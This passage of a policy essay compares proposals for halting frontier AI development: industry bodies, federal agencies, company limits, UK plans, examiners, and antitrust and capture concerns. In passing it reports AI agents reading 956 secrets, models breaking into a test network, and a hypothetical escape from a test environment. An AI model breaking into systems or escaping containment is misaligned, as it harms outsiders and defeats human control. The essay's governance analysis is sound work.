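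Yet company insiders also ordered the pauses that followed, and outsiders have biases too. The public blames regulators for disasters they allowed but rarely notices benefits they delayed, which can make officials too cautious. Officials can also be too lenient. In autumn 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by December 31, so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in March, and the two sides agreed to shut the plant on February 16. Workers then found that acid had eaten into the reactor's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of steel at one point. The commission's inspector general concluded that officials had agreed to wait largely to spare the owner the expense of an earlier shutdown.

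The Davis-Besse nuclear plant case shows that an official with the power to halt operations may not use it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did keep the plant closed for about two years, until it was satisfied with the repairs, and its inspector general published criticism of how the commission had handled the case. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has published nothing comparable about its decisions.

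If the problem is companies' biased judgement, an independent auditor who reports to the directors might be enough. The case for an outside power to halt also requires a reason to think that companies would ignore the auditor. There is little public evidence either way, because no outside reviewer appears to have openly urged a frontier developer to halt and been refused.

### Could outsiders decide in time?

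On July 19, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets between the alert and the shutdown, so a regulator who needed a day to call a meeting would have acted far too late. Governments would also have to hire from the few hundred people who assess frontier models for a living. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's June blueprint, finds that the blueprint's main requirements have unstated prerequisites. For example, an agency can't enforce a limit on hacking ability until people agree on how to measure it.

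The best arrangement gives outsiders the slower decisions. The company can stop a run within minutes, and an outside body can then decide whether it stays stopped. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for weeks in August, which would have given outsiders time to read the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, which built the practice network that OpenAI's Astra models broke into, has shown that a government can employ capable testers. But judging whether a training run is safe to resume is harder than testing a finished model, and whether outsiders can do it well remains unproven. They could plausibly handle restarts and long halts, but not the first hour of an emergency.

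### An industry body on the FINRA model

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The industry would fund the body, and companies would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported growing support for the idea later that month. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have started work.

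FINRA has power because brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, so expulsion puts them out of business. An AI company, however, could leave a voluntary body that asked it to stop. If Congress made membership compulsory, the courts might still require the government to approve serious penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel one brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

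The 30-day period is also too late for dangers that arise during training or testing, as the Hugging Face attack did.

### A federal agency that could stop training

In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration because a federal agency could block a release from its first day. His November essay went further, proposing that government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models. The government could then block an internal training run as well as a release.

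An agency would set capability thresholds. It could stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, even if no disaster was imminent. Parekh compares this to a licence to train. The halt would presumably last until the company made the required improvements. Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined administrative process, and companies can normally challenge a US agency's orders in federal court.

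He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that, once AI is improving itself, it might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for waits of 60 to 90 days. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because the company can keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

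### Limits that companies set for themselves

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control. Parekh notes that the proposal includes no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement. A company would therefore judge for itself whether it had to halt, and outsiders could not appeal its decision.

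OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight.

A company can use perplexity as an early warning of a model's ability, before the later stages of training. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still train the model to be much better at hacking. Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside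 it, and a workable limit would depend heavily on those.

### The UK committee's plan

British MPs, by contrast, want the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide what risks are acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute isn't a regulator, and the MPs observe that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute's assessment differs from a company's.

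The committee sensibly treats weak controls on training and internal use as a separate gap. But most leading developers train their models in the United States or China, so a British order, like an EU recall, could affect sales but not development. The MPs are also collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention, which the UK could promote during its G20 presidency in 2027.

### Examiners inside the company

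ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), published in August, outlines a system of federal examiners. The government would set binding standards for each developer's safety framework, and its examiners would check that the developer met them. Accredited private verifiers would help with these checks only once their market was robust enough to resist capture by the companies. The paper also calls for a fair procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment if a developer breaks clear standards or its model seriously endangers the public. Amodei's plan also includes outside evaluators with employee-like access, modelled on bank supervision.

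Nuclear regulation combines inspection with the power to halt operations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each American plant. They report what they see to the commission, which can issue a shutdown order that takes effect immediately. The owner may demand a hearing.

Examiners achieve little if their agency is slow to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. An examiner at an AI company needs to be able to send an urgent warning straight to someone who can order a halt.

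Congress is considering a version that relies on private verifiers from the start. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their risk management continuously, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, adds that the bill contains an emergency authority. The bill's penalties reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that would lose $3 million a day by stopping might prefer to pay the fine, so penalties of that size can't replace an order to halt.

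| Proposal | Who would decide | What would trigger a halt | How long it could last | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal oversight; FINRA's board has more public members than industry ones | Major risks found before release | As long as companies cooperate, while membership is voluntary | On FINRA's model, the company, to the federal overseer and then the courts |
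| Amodei's federal agency | Agency officials, using government or licensed testers | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Presumably until the safeguards catch up | The company, through an administrative process and the courts |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Each company | A model reaches an agreed limit | Until the company shows that its safeguards are adequate | Nobody outside the company has a role |
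| UK committee's plan | The government, accountable to Parliament | The report's summary specifies none | The summary sets no limit | The company could normally ask a court for judicial review |
| ARI's examiners | Federal officials, informed by examiners | A breach of clear standards, or substantial risk to the public | Presumably until the developer meets the standards | The company, under a procedure defined in advance |

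### Is it regulatory capture?

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The accusation is that a leading company is helping to write rules that will protect it from competitors.

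Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so an agency might well halt Anthropic before anyone else. That doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a threshold that stops every company at the same level also stops challengers from overtaking the leader with a stronger model. Small companies may bear some of the costs too. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds in AI bills spare them compliance burdens.

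The charge is weaker against a rule that applies only after an accident. If a company's agents have broken into someone else's system, requiring outside approval before the work resumes gives that company no advantage over its competitors. For capability thresholds, the government should write and test the standards itself, with developers as witnesses. ARI's plan to rely on government examiners first would protect better against capture than an industry-funded body.

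### The antitrust dispute

Altman responded to Amodei's September essay by writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). Hassabis and Elon Musk also backed the call within hours. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

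American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, but each company may decide on its own to slow down. The subscribers therefore have to show that there was an agreement, and replies to an essay seem like weak evidence of one. If they do show it, the companies' good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition was itself a danger because it would lead to unsafe buildings.

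Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Caution is reasonable because companies could use a broad exemption to keep prices high or shut out a competitor. In their guidance, regulators could tell companies that they may share test methods and accident reports.

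But guidance covers only what the government would prosecute, so customers could still sue. It is probably enough for exchanging information but too weak for a joint pause. A halt ordered by an agency avoids much of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same order haven't made a deal with one another. They may also lobby together for a law that creates such an agency. This is a practical argument for putting the power to halt outside the company, and it holds whether or not insiders are biased.

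### Political misuse

A government could halt a company's work because its owner supports the opposition, or clear a dangerous model because its developer is an ally. Amodei's defined process is meant to prevent what he calls arbitrary, secretive decisions. Published criteria and written reasons would help a court detect favouritism. A bad order would do less damage if it expired quickly and officials needed new evidence to renew it.

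None of this helps if officials refuse to act. Parekh recounts that the Trump administration dismissed the September call for a slowdown as a hoax. Officials who think the danger is invented won't order a halt. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, which would leave states able to act. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but to pass a law they will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A company committee with its own power to stop work therefore remains useful even if the country also has a regulator.

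### A restart while a competitor continues

A hypothetical developer halts its largest training run because its agents escaped from a test environment. Twelve days later, engineers have fixed the flaw that let the agents out, and the chief executive wants to restart the run. The safety staff want four more weeks of tests. A competitor two months behind is still training a similar model.

Restarting now carries an 8% chance of another escape, which would do $2 billion of harm, almost all of it to outsiders. Four weeks of tests would halve that chance, preventing $80 million of expected harm. Waiting would cost the developer $50 million, made up of $20 million for idle chips and staff and $30 million in profit that would go to the competitor.

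The $30 million mostly moves from one company to another, so waiting costs society about $20 million, and from society's standpoint the developer should wait. But the developer benefits financially from waiting only if it expects to bear more than five-eighths of the harm.

Under the company design, a committee of outside directors must approve the restart, and an auditor advises them. The auditor spends three days reading the logs and finds the same flaw in two other test environments. The committee refuses to approve the restart. A week later, the chief executive tells the directors that customers are leaving, that the competitor has worse safeguards, and that further delay would give it the lead. The directors can't check the claim about safeguards, because their auditor has no access to the competitor. They might hold out for the full four weeks or settle for two.

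Under the outside design, an agency has examiners at both companies. The agency can keep a halted run stopped for 30 days if it gives written reasons, and the developer can appeal to a court. The examiners find the same flaw at the developer, then look for it at the competitor. If the competitor has it too, and faces the same odds, halting both runs for four weeks prevents $160 million of expected harm and costs about $40 million, and neither company loses customers to the other. If the competitor doesn't have the flaw, it carries on and gains business because it did better work.

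The agency can check the chief executive's claim about the competitor and act on the answer, but it loses that advantage if the competitor is in China. The developer then loses the full $50 million by waiting, as it would under the company design, and the agency has to decide whether halting is worth a stronger Chinese position. A shortage of examiners could also delay the decision. If the agency takes six weeks to reach a decision that needed four, the developer loses another $25 million at the same weekly rate, with no gain in safety.

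A law could combine the two designs by letting the company's staff and committee stop any work immediately and requiring the agency's consent only to resume work after a confirmed breach. At OpenAI in 2026, such a rule could have covered the hacking evaluations that resumed on July 7 and the large training run that resumed on August 28.
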